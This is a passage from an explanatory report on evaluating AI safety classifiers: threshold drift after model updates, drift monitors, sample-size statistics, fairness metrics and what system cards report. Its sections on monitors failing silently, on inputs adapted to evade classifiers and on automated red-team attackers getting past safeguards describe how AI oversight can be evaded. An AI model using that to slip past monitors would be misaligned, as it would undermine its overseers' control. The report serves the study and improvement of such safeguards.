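Shire and Kim explain most of these changes with two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the benign prompts' scores. In the earlier example with two groups of users, group A's benign scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its FPR was 1% at a threshold of 2.33. If an update moves the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the threshold is (2.33 − 0.5) / 1.2 = 1.52 standard deviations above the mean, and the FPR rises to 6.4%. The change in the mean alone would raise it to 3.4%, which was group B's rate, and the change in the standard deviation alone would raise it to 2.6%.

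AUROC can stay the same while error rates change. If the update turns every score x into 0.5 + 1.2x, for both harmful and benign prompts, the order of the scores doesn't change. If the harmful prompts originally had a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the TPR at a fixed threshold would rise from 75% to 93%, much as it did in the real tests.

The full model takes the old benign scores, rescales them to the new mean and standard deviation, and counts how many reach the threshold, so it doesn't assume a normal distribution. It was tested 63 times on the second group of updates, at several layers of each language model, and the calculated change in the FPR was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 90.5% of tests. Many of those rates had hardly changed, however. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model was that close in 77%, compared with 41%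 for a version that used only the mean. The full model needs scores from the updated language model, so it can explain a change but can't predict one before the update exists.

### A check and a repair without new labels

A company can measure the new FPR without labelling anything if it has kept the benign prompts that it used to set the threshold. It runs them through the updated model and counts how many reach the threshold. Shire and Kim tried this on 156 combinations of a model update and a layer, and called a combination damaged if the FPR had at least doubled or halved. They compared the count with three other checks:

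| Check | Damaged cases it flagged | Undamaged cases it cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Count stored benign prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Estimate the FPR from their mean and standard deviation | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Test for any change in their score distribution | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Look for a large drop in AUROC, or a low one | 1.9% | 100% |

Testing for any change in the scores catches slightly more damage, but it raises false alarms in almost half of the undamaged cases, because scores can change without affecting the distribution near the threshold.

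If the FPR has moved, the company can choose a new threshold that 1% of the stored prompts reach. This brought the average FPR to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests, but it doesn't restore the old TPR. The probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the first Mistral update. After the update, it caught 79.1% at the old threshold and 35.1% at the new one. The stored prompts must also resemble current harmless traffic and contain no harmful prompts. In the worst case, when the highest-scoring harmful prompts made up 1% of the stored set, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

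### Watching live scores

Stored prompts can reveal a change in the model, but not in what users send. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) looks for changes in what users send by comparing a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed sample of earlier ones. The monitor finds the cutoff at which the share of scores above it differs most between the two samples. If 10% of the earlier scores and 40% of the latest ones are above 0.3, the gap at 0.3 is 30 percentage points. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest gap exceeds a limit that Leong set using streams of harmless prompts.

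The 800 test runs covered four classifiers and five kinds of change. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 mostly harmful ones. A detection counted as valid only if the alarm came after the change and the monitor raised none on a matching stream with no change. By that standard, 86.8% of runs succeeded. With the 100-score window, the alarm came after an average of 40 new prompts. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run, so the failures were all false alarms on harmless prompts.

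The 86.8% figure is weak evidence that the monitor can tell when a classifier has become less accurate, because a perfect classifier would also have given the 300 harmful prompts much higher scores and set off the alarm. Real changes are also likely to be smaller than this one. In another test, the monitor detected changes reliably only once about 20% of the traffic had changed. It would probably miss a tenfold increase in harmful prompts from 0.1% to 1% of traffic.

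In simulation, a method that adds up small deviations over time detected a 4% change after about 930 prompts. But its false alarm rate is unclear, because two runs of the same experiment on varied harmless traffic gave rates of 100% and 6.6%, and Leong could not reconcile them.

The original monitor also gave more false alarms on varied traffic. Leong set its limit using prompts from one source, then tested it on harmless prompts from five, including code, creative writing and long conversations. The share of unchanged streams that set off an alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. After Leong reset the limit using the mixed traffic, the share fell to 2.6%. Before the test, Leong had removed the 62% of creative-writing prompts that the classifier flagged, so real traffic could be harder still.

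When people adapt their messages to a classifier, its scores may not show the change. In tests with 22 harmful inputs that a classifier had wrongly scored as safe, the monitor on that classifier missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. The inputs' low scores looked just like those of harmless prompts. A second classifier can help, but only if the same inputs don't fool it too. In a related experiment, comparing the two classifiers' scores exposed 37 of 49 such inputs.

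Sandoval and Topcu instead monitor how often their probes flag the classifier's verdicts as doubtful. They gradually introduced a new category of harm into recorded traffic, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new material reached 11.5% of traffic. It also raised false alarms on 14 of 90 streams with no new material. In a separate experiment, retraining the probes on freshly labelled cases met the repair standard in 79 of 100 episodes, with at most 1,500 labels each. That standard allowed the share of violations caught to be up to five percentage points lower than before the change, and retraining increased the share caught in only 44 of the 79 repairs.

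Recalibrating a monitor can also cause it to treat harmful traffic as normal. Sandoval and Topcu introduced several categories of harm one after another. After each repair, they recalibrated the monitor on traffic that still contained the earlier categories. Two of the five sequences ended when a new category never set off an alarm. Without an alarm nobody labels any cases, so the operator could not tell whether the new material was getting through.

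### Monitors that fail without notice

A monitor can stop working and still appear to give answers. Leong asked three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the risk of 100 prompts from 0 to 1. These models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and the operator can limit total tokens to save money. With a limit of 16 tokens, all three models used every token on reasoning and returned an empty reply every time. With 500 tokens, they gave valid scores for at least 99% of prompts and separated harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly.

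The effect of an empty reply depends on how the surrounding software scores it. Leong's first version recorded it as the maximum risk score, so several models wrongly appeared to rate everything as dangerous. Software that recorded it as zero would let every harmful prompt through.

An intermediate limit would be harder to notice, because an operator who tested the system on a few harmless questions would find that it worked. At 80 tokens, o3 gave a valid score for about 13% of the harmful prompts, while Leong's fitted curve implies nearly 100% for simple harmless ones. The harmful prompts were also longer, so their harmfulness may not be the reason they needed more tokens. These are older models, and newer ones may need different limits, but an operator can count empty replies without labels and should treat each one as a failure.

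An automatic correction can also fail unnoticed. After an alarm, Leong tried to adjust each classifier's uncertainty estimates by giving more weight to old labelled cases that resembled the new traffic. The goal was for each set of possible labels to include the right one 90% of the time. For three of the four classifiers, the program that measured resemblance rated old and new cases as completely different, so it gave every old case the same minimum weight and the correction was almost useless. Reducing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 numbers per case fixed this for Llama Guard on one kind of change, raising the share of sets that included the right label from 55.5% to 88.5%.

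### What only labelled live cases can reveal

Without labels, an operator can see what share of traffic a filter flags but, as with Anthropic's 0.05% flag rate, not how many flags are correct. The number of misses is just as uncertain. Suppose a filter flags 2,000 of a million messages. Either of these situations would explain it:

| | Harm is rarer and the filter catches nearly all of it | Harm is more common and the filter misses most of it |
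|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Harmful messages flagged | 990 | 1,000 |
| Harmful messages missed | 10 | 2,000 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 1,010 | 1,000 |

Classifier scores can reveal a change in the error rate only if missed messages score differently from harmless ones, and messages adapted to evade the classifier may not. Monitoring scores also can't detect a policy change, because the classifier still gives each message the same score.

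Another model can estimate which decisions are wrong, but it has to generalize from older labelled cases. Faulkner and colleagues prompted GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples from other datasets to judge whether a guard model's decisions were correct. For the weakest guard model, Granite Guardian, its judgements were right 84% of the time, compared with 58% for assuming that every decision was correct. For Qwen3Guard, three versions of this method beat that assumption on only six to eight of the 13 datasets. An operator with a new kind of traffic wouldn't know in advance whether the estimates were accurate.

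Labelling real messages may also be impossible for some services. Faulkner and colleagues note that major AI platforms offer settings under which they keep no user data or restrict human review. Where review is allowed, companies naturally start with the messages the filter flagged. In the example above, reviewers would then measure a precision of 49.5% in one situation and 50% in the other. To learn that the filter had missed about 2,000 messages, they would have to label a random sample of the 998,000 it let through.

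## How much data does a claim about rare errors or group gaps need?

A test with no errors doesn't prove that a classifier makes none. Suppose a filter has a false positive rate (FPR) of p, and a tester runs n independent benign prompts through it. The chance that it flags none of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the FPR is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a classifier makes no errors on n benign cases, the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate (FPR) is the value p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. With any higher FPR, an error-free test would happen less than one time in 20. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To support a claim that the FPR is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 benign cases with no errors, and 3,000 more for each further subgroup the claim covers.

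Anthropic's nuclear classifier raised no false alarms on a test of more than 300 prompts, but only about 27% of those prompts were harmless. If there were about 80 harmless prompts, the true false positive rate could have been as high as 3.7%, or 37,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations.

To pass an error-free test reliably, a classifier has to be much better than the claim. A filter with a true FPR of 0.05% meets the 0.1% claim comfortably, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. Testers can allow for some errors if they run more cases:

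| Errors found | Benign cases needed to support an FPR below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 3 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

Testers have to choose the number of cases in advance. A tester who keeps adding cases until the result looks good enough will support false claims more than 5% of the time.

### Intervals for small counts

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. These are exact intervals for four tests that all measured an FPR of 1%:

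| Errors | Benign cases | 95% interval for the FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 3 | 300 | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The relative uncertainty in a measured error rate depends mostly on the number of errors observed. A tester needs about 100 errors to estimate the rate to within a fifth of its value. If the false positive rate is 0.1%, finding that many takes about 100,000 benign cases.

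The common shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors fails when errors are few. For one error in 100 cases, it gives a range from −0.95% to 2.95%. For no errors, it gives a range from zero to zero, which would mean the true error rate is certain to be zero.

### Cases that resemble one another

These calculations assume independent cases, but test sets often contain many prompts from one template or many photographs of one person. Grother and colleagues warn that the lowest false match rate a test can measure with N comparisons is somewhat above 3/N, because testers use the same photograph in many comparisons. Their 195 billion pairs of immigration photographs came from fewer than 900,000 images. If the pairs were treated as independent, the rule of three would support a rate of one in 65 billion, which is far lower than that many images can establish.

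A standard correction estimates how many independent cases would be equally informative. If the cases come in clusters of m, and the errors of two cases in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, then:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a tester writes 100 templates and makes 30 prompts from each. If results for prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 prompts give as much information as about 770 independent ones, and an error-free result supports an FPR below 0.4%, not 0.1%. If the filter always treats prompts from the same template alike, they give only as much information as 100 independent prompts, and the bound is 3%.

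Judging by the published standard error, the roughly 590 searches for Black women in the British police test gave only about as much information as 130 independent searches. Adding photographs of other women would have helped more than adding photographs of the same women.

### Wrong labels

More data doesn't correct wrong labels. If a share e of the supposedly benign cases is really harmful, the test gives:

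measured FPR = (1 − e) × true FPR + e × TPR

Suppose a filter has a true FPR of 0.1% and a true positive rate (TPR) of 90%. If 0.5% of the cases labeled benign are actually harmful, its measured FPR is about 0.55%, more than five times the true rate. Testing on ten times as many cases with the same rate of label errors would make the estimate more precise but leave it centered on 0.55%.

Testers can recheck the cases that look like errors. In 10,000 supposedly benign cases, this filter would flag about 55, and a reviewer would find that 45 of them were actually harmful. But rechecking apparent errors alone can only improve the classifier's score. It misses harmless cases that annotators labelled harmful and the filter flagged, which is how biased labels hide false positives in text. To find those, reviewers also have to recheck a random sample of the decisions that look correct.

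Official records contain mistakes too. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, reports that in searches of 12 million mugshots, some pairs recorded as different people score as high as true matches. Some of these pairs are twins or siblings. Others are the same person recorded under two identities, so the test counts a false match when the algorithm correctly recognizes them.

Wrong group labels can hide a gap. In one database that NIST uses to compare searches by sex and region of birth, about 0.2% of people have photographs with conflicting records of their sex. Errors at that rate hardly affect a comparison between large groups of men and women, but they can distort the measured rate for a small group more. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people belong to a rare group, and 1% of the other 9,900 are mislabeled as members. About half of the people labeled as members then don't belong to the group.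 If the true FPR is 5% in the rare group and 1% elsewhere, the measured rate for the rare group is about 3%.

The ISO/IEC standard for measuring group differences in biometric systems (2024) says that testers should not infer a person's group from the photograph under test. A distorting lens, for example, could affect both the inferred group and the match.

### How chance creates gaps

Suppose a filter has a true false positive rate of 1% in each of ten groups, and a tester runs 300 benign cases per group. The chance that a particular group shows no errors is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The chance that at least one of the ten shows none is 1 − (1 − 0.049)^10, or about 40%. When that happens, the ratio of the highest measured rate to the lowest is infinite, even though the true rates are equal.

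The highest rate is also misleading. There is a 58% chance that at least one group has six or more errors, and so a measured FPR of at least 2%, which is at least twice its true rate. Even with 3,000 cases per group, the worst group's rate would typically be about 1.8 times the best group's.

Searching many groups for a significant difference produces false findings in the same way. By the usual standard, a test has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. If a tester runs one independent test on each of 50 groups and no group really differs, the chance of at least one false finding is 92%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which allows each of the 50 tests only a 0.1% chance of a false finding. The rule of three, which divides three by the claimed error rate to get the number of error-free cases needed, then has to use about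 seven instead of three. To support the claim that all 50 groups have an FPR below 0.1%, the tester needs about 6,900 error-free cases in each group, or 345,000 altogether.

A stricter standard also makes real differences easier to miss. ISO/IEC therefore require testers to write a plan before they begin. It must name the groups and the size of difference that matter, and state the sample size, the acceptable risk of finding a difference that isn't real and the acceptable risk of missing one that is. If both risks take their conventional values, 5% and 20%, a comparison of two groups needs roughly these numbers:

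| True FPRs of the two groups | Benign cases needed in each |
|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 1,100 |

A test with 1,100 cases per group would therefore usually reveal a tenfold gap like the one in the last row, but would often miss a twofold one.

### Small intersections

The worst-affected group is often an intersection, such as elderly women from one region, and each added trait makes the group much smaller. If 5% of test cases come from that region, 10% from elderly people and half from women, and these traits are independent, a test of 10,000 cases includes only 25 from elderly women in that region. Even if the classifier makes no errors on those 25, the upper bound on its error rate for the group is 11%.

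NIST combines neighbouring countries into regions to get larger samples and make the results easier to interpret. It doesn't combine all of Asia, because that would put people with very different features into one group. Any pooling can hide a difference, as the combined rate for Black men and women did in the police test.

A statistical model can instead estimate the effects of sex, age and origin from all the data at once, so that data from larger groups improves the estimates for small ones. Grother and colleagues note that mixed-effects models, which can also account for differences between individuals, work well with groups of unequal size, but did not use them in their study. These models depend on assumptions about how traits combine. In the police test, false positives were more common for women than men among Black volunteers, but the reverse was true among Asian volunteers, so a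 model with a single effect for sex would have been wrong about at least one of those groups.

### Reducing many gaps to one number

NIST's running table for face recognition summarizes the differences between 50 groups in several ways, three of which are easy to compare. The worst-to-best ratio divides the highest group error rate by the lowest, and the worst-to-geometric-mean ratio divides it by the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n rates). The Gini coefficient is the average difference between two groups' rates divided by twice the mean rate. It is 0 when all groups have the same rate and 1 when one group has all the errors.

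Here are the three measures for three invented filters, each tested on four groups:

| Filter | FPRs of the four groups | Worst to best | Worst to geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 20 | 2.1 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.05%, 0.05%, 0.05%, 0.25% | 5 | 3.3 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 1% | 10 | 3.2 | 0.55 |

Which filter is the most unequal depends on the measure. It is A by the worst-to-best ratio, because one group does unusually well; B by the geometric mean ratio, because one group does much worse than the other three; and C by the Gini coefficient, because the groups split into two halves with very different rates.

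Yet no group has a lower FPR with A or C than with B. A buyer who chose A for its low Gini coefficient would give three of the four groups at least four times as many false alarms as B would. NIST faced this problem in its 2022 draft report on summary measures and found none that fully suited its results, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. Its leading candidate was the geometric mean ratio, which was between 1 and 2 for missed matches with nearly all the algorithms but ranged from just over 6 to more than 300 for false matches.

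One developer, Corsight, used the same results to claim that it led in reducing bias. Its ratio was 1.01 for missed matches but 20.63 for false matches. It based its claim on equal false match rates for men and women across Black and white test groups, but the rate could still be much higher in some other group.

The two ratios also can't be calculated when a group has no errors, because they divide by zero. Vemury and Howard (2022), in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, favoured the Gini coefficient partly because it can still be calculated when some groups have no errors. However, chance inflates the Gini coefficient. In the earlier example of ten identical groups, its true value is zero, but the measured value would average about 0.32 with 300 cases per group, slightly more than filter A's, and about 0.10 with 3,000 cases per group.

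Vemury and Howard also point out that an algorithm could be perfectly fair by declaring every pair of faces a match, since its false match rate would be 100% for everyone. They recommend looking at accuracy and inequality together and discarding any algorithm that another one beats on both. This left nine of 127 algorithms from NIST's 2019 study. Choosing among those nine is a value judgement. One missed 0.38% of matches and had an inequality score of 0.37, while another missed only 0.22% but scored 0.54 on inequality.

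NIST says that the ISO/IEC standard mandates both the geometric mean ratio and the Gini coefficient, while *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) says that it requires differences and ratios for each group but prescribes no single measure of fairness. Both accounts can be true if the standard requires two measures without making either one the deciding measure. The standard leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a difference is acceptable. It doesn't cover age estimation, so it can't support a claim that an age check is fair.

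### Equalities that cannot hold together

Even with unlimited data and perfect labels, some gaps are unavoidable. Let p be the prevalence of harmful messages in a group and PPV (positive predictive value) the precision of the filter's alarms. Per message, the filter correctly flags p(1 − FNR) and wrongly flags (1 − p)FPR. By the definition of precision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for every correct one, so:

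(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives a relation named after the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a filter has a precision of 80% and misses 20% of harmful messages in each of two groups, which differ only in prevalence. For every 1,000 messages:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 20% |
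| Harmful messages | 100 | 200 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 160 |
| False alarms | 20 | 40 |
| Harmless messages | 900 | 800 |
| FPR | 2.2% | 5% |

An alarm is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the filter catches the same share of harmful messages in each. Yet it is more than twice as likely to flag a harmless message from group 2 as one from group 1. If the prevalence of harmful messages differs, precision, false positive rate and false negative rate can't all be equal across groups unless the filter makes no false alarms or catches no harmful messages.

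Equalizing any two of FPR, FNR and precision creates a gap in the third. If both groups had an FPR of 2.2% and an FNR of 20%, precision would be 80% in group 1 and 90% in group 2. If both had an FPR of 2.2% and a precision of 80%, the filter would have to miss 64% of group 2's harmful messages. A developer can therefore advertise equal precision for a filter that flags one group's innocent users far more often. Those users care most about the FPR, reviewers about precision, and potential victims about the FNR, and calculation can't settle whose interest should come first.

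### Changing the thresholds

An operator can still try to equalize one rate by raising the common threshold or giving each group its own. Grother and colleagues list a higher common threshold among the measures that may be effective, although it increases misses in every group. They suggest that an operator might reasonably leave the threshold alone if the worst-affected group rarely uses the system, as with elderly people at a nightclub. In firmer guidance from 2025, NIST advises operators to set the threshold for the group with the most false positives.

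That advice depends on identifying the right group. In the example of ten identical groups, an operator would often find one with an apparent FPR of 2% and raise the threshold to halve that rate. For the invented filter with normally distributed scores, halving an FPR of 1% lowers the TPR from 75% to 66%. The operator would miss more harm in every group to correct a difference that didn't exist. Remeasuring the group that looked worst on new cases would usually reveal the mistake.

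Grother and colleagues reject separate thresholds for each group because of the risk from stolen passports and because the operator would have to work out each threshold and record everyone's group.

Separate thresholds also need enough data for each group. Suppose an operator has 300 benign cases per group and sets each threshold at the third-highest score, aiming for a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. The true FPR at that threshold will usually be somewhere between 0.2% and 2.4%. Two groups with identical score distributions could therefore end up with quite different FPRs, even though the procedure is meant to equalize them.

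*Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports that the ISO/IEC standard also recommends using one threshold for everyone in evaluations. For comparison with earlier work, the paper includes results that use a separate threshold for each group, chosen to maximize that group's accuracy, but it describes those results as "overly optimistic" about fairness.

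## What should a safety evaluation report about a classifier?

Grother and colleagues complained in 2019 that papers and news stories about bias in face recognition often discussed accuracy without naming the kind of error. They listed seven things to describe whenever error rates differ between groups, and each has an equivalent for a content filter:

| For a face recognition system | For a content filter |
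|---|---|
| The system's purpose | What the filter should block, and under which written policy |
| The stage where the difference arises, such as the camera or the comparison | The part that makes the error, such as a probe, a second classifier or a human reviewer |
| The kind of error, including failures to process a face | False positives, false negatives and inputs that get no usable score |
| Differences in how long the process takes or how hard it is to use | Delays, repeated attempts and extra checks |
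| The threshold, whether it is fixed, and the target false positive rate | The same, for every harm category with its own threshold |
| The group with more errors, including combinations of traits | The people, languages, dialects and topics with more errors |
| The consequences of an error and how to correct it | What happens to a flagged message or account, and how the user can appeal |

The row on delay and difficulty is easy to overlook. If a filter blocks a nurse's question twice and accepts her third wording, an evaluator who checks only whether she got an answer will count no errors, although the filter made two.

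Grother and colleagues wrote the list to describe group differences, so it leaves out other facts a buyer needs, such as how common harmful cases are in deployment and how old the results are.

### Model cards

Machine learning researchers have a similar list, called a model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) that developers publish this short document with each model. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the card's nine sections, four of which concern error rates: the groups and conditions that affect performance, the metrics and how the developer calculated them, the test data, and the results for each group and combination of groups. One of the two example cards in the 2018 paper was for a toxicity classifier.

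*Position* (2026), a paper on fairness tests for generative models, notes that model cards recommend subgroup results without requiring them and offer limited help in comparing versions over time. It proposes "fairness cards" that require subgroup results, the evaluation date, a version number for the set of test prompts, and results from runs with different random seeds. Repeated runs are useful for any classifier that is a language model, because it may give the same prompt different verdicts.

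### A worked example

Combining these formats with the problems described so far gives eight things to report about a safety classifier:

- the test population
- both error rates at the deployed threshold
- error rates at other thresholds
- subgroup rates with confidence intervals
- expected precision at the live prevalence
- results on shifted inputs
- the date and the version of everything tested
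- a plan for measuring again

A company could report most of them in one table for the invented 99% filter. The details added in the table are also invented, and the ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Blocks requests for help with cyberattacks; a blocked user sees a notice and can appeal |
| Test population | 5,000 harmful prompts written by contractors and 5,000 benign prompts from live traffic, each labelled by two people |
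| Benign prompts flagged | 50 of 5,000, or 1% (0.7% to 1.3%) |
| Harmful prompts missed | 50 of 5,000, or 1% (0.7% to 1.3%) |
| Prompts without a usable score | None of 10,000 |
| Expected precision | 1% if one prompt in 10,000 is harmful; 9% if one in 1,000 is; 0.1% if one in 100,000 is |
| Harmless prompts about computer security | Flags 60 of 500, or 12% (9% to 15%) |
| Harmful prompts reworded after a block | Misses 150 of 500, or 30% (26% to 34%) |
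| Version and date | Filter 2.1, policy 4 and chatbot model 7, tested in November 2026 |
| Next measurement | Before any change to the filter, policy or chatbot model, and at least every three months |

The headline figure of 99% is still correct, but a security researcher can now see that the filter will often block legitimate work. A company worried about determined attackers can see that rewording gets three in ten harmful prompts past the filter.

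The second table covers other thresholds. Its figures are based on normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for benign prompts and 4.65 for harmful prompts.

| Threshold | Benign flagged | Harmful missed | Precision if one prompt in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.83 | 3.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 2.33 (deployed) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2.83 | 0.23% | 3.4% | 4.0% |
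| 3.33 | 0.04% | 9.3% | 17% |

At the deployed threshold, reviewers would read about 10,100 flagged prompts per million. At a threshold of 3.33, they would read about 525, but the filter would miss nine times as many harmful prompts. A company with few reviewers might accept that. But it should run a larger test first, because a test with 5,000 benign prompts would produce only about two false positives at that threshold, too few to estimate the false positive rate reliably.

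The third table divides the same test by language:

| Language | Benign flagged | Harmful missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 40 of 4,000, or 1.0% (0.7% to 1.4%) | 16 of 4,000, or 0.4% (0.2% to 0.6%) |
| Spanish | 8 of 800, or 1.0% (0.4% to 2.0%) | 8 of 800, or 1.0% (0.4% to 2.0%) |
| Hindi | 2 of 200, or 1.0% (0.1% to 3.6%) | 26 of 200, or 13% (8.7% to 18.5%) |

The filter misses about one harmful Hindi prompt in eight. Hindi prompts make up only 4% of the test but account for 26 of the 50 misses. They double the overall miss rate from 0.5% to 1%, which is still low enough to hide the problem. The intervals also show that the true false positive rate for Hindi could be more than three times the rate for English, even though the three measured rates look similar.

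A company that publishes these figures can also use them to check its filter on live traffic. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, the filter should flag about 1% of all prompts. If it starts flagging 3%, the extra flags are almost certainly false alarms, because harmful prompts would otherwise have to make up about 2% of traffic, 200 times the expected share.

### What developers publish now

NIST's report cards for age estimators already include many of these items. The card for daon_001, a program from the Irish company Daon, gives the error rates at different challenge ages, the date Daon submitted the program, the date NIST last updated the results, and the share of photographs for which the program gave no estimate.

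AI companies publish system cards that describe each new model's abilities and risks. The cybersecurity chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 clearly explains the classifier's purpose, stages and consequences. It describes the same two-stage design as Anthropic's earlier filters, a probe followed by a second classifier, and names Claude Opus 4.8 as the older model that usually answers blocked requests. The policy allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers are less likely to have the source code.

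The chapter also covers both kinds of error. Anthropic measured the share of harmful examples that the safeguards caught, and says that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" this test. A saturated test can't show whether the next version is better, or how the classifiers would do on harder examples. Anthropic measured false alarms on samples of real traffic and found that Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive programming than Fable 5 but more than Claude Opus 5. It also compared block rates for vulnerability research, and noted that Claude Sonnet 5's safeguards didn't catch every forbidden request. Without that warning, a reader might mistake a low block rate for a sign of a better filter.

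These block rates don't give the false positive rate for all harmless traffic. Anthropic drew the vulnerability research from conversations that its monitoring probes had selected, so harmless conversations that the probes didn't select may be missing. The "purely defensive" label came from a language model. If that model makes the same mistakes as the classifier, some false alarms will be counted as correct blocks.

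Anthropic describes its choice of threshold only in general terms. It chose a "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a temporarily wider one for that model. Customers can infer that Anthropic accepted more false alarms to catch more attacks. But Fable 5.1's cybersecurity chapter doesn't give the threshold, error rates at alternative thresholds or an estimate of precision on live traffic, so customers can't tell how many more false alarms Anthropic accepted or how much protection it gained in return.

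The evidence on adaptive attackers is better. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker can make up to 400 calls to the model on each task, finds out when the safeguards block it, and can go back and try another approach. Outside firms also attacked the system. One, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to seek useful answers to 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use ones, which have both harmful and legitimate uses. It succeeded on two dual-use queries and no harmful ones. By the rule of three, zero successes in 100 is still compatible with a success rate of up to 3% on similar harmful queries.

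Other figures in the card are easy to mistake for the product's error rates. Anthropic reports that on its chat service, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% ± 0.06% of harmless requests on sensitive topics. Anthropic ran this test without the extra classifiers it uses in production, so the figure covers only the model's own refusals and leaves out the classifiers' false alarms, which users also face.

Outside tests of Fable 5 show how much its classifiers can affect benchmark scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that they cut its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the safeguards sent to a weaker model and 22.0% overall, which implies that they diverted about 15% of the tasks.

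Sample sizes make published rates much more useful. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests about elections and refused one of 300 legitimate ones (0.33%). From these sample sizes, readers can calculate that the true refusal rate for similar legitimate requests could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.8%, and that the model might mishandle up to 1% of similar harmful ones.

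In its published summary of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also addresses both kinds of error, claiming a "Pareto improvement" over an earlier model, meaning that the new one handles unsafe requests better and refuses fewer harmless ones. The claim is about the model's own responses, so it doesn't give the operating point of any separate classifier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log, a practice other developers could copy. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

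A safety evaluation should report when the classifier was tested, because these products change quickly. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported the August update that cut biology blocks by about 85%, so an undated false positive rate for "Fable 5" could describe the filter before or after that change. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor only ten weeks after the Fable 5.1 card came out.

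Tests also change. Anthropic warns that its results for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it keeps updating its evaluations. When it removed two tasks from the automated attack test and added seven, it also ran three older models on the new version. Readers can therefore compare all four models on the same tasks, which they couldn't do with scores from separate cards.

### What the rules require

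Regulators ask for less than this. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy (Article 15) and to state that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe performance for particular groups of people (Article 13). The Act doesn't prescribe a metric, so a provider may still lead with an average. Its list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, such as police face searches, but not chatbot content filters as such. When passed in 2024, the Act set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as face searches.

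Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers the EU's code of practice for these models and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Both concern how a company assesses and limits severe risks, but neither sets a format for reporting a classifier's error rates.

Ofcom's rules for age checks come closer to the list above. They require a method to be technically accurate in laboratory tests and robust in real conditions. It must also be reliable, meaning that its results are reproducible and rest on trustworthy evidence, and fair, meaning that it avoids or minimizes bias. But Ofcom's guidance sets no minimum score for any of these four criteria, so two providers with very different error rates could both claim to comply.

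Outside evaluators could check error rates that a company doesn't want to publish. Anthropic already works with some under its compliance framework, and says their findings contribute to its decisions about launching models.

### Where the comparison with faces breaks down

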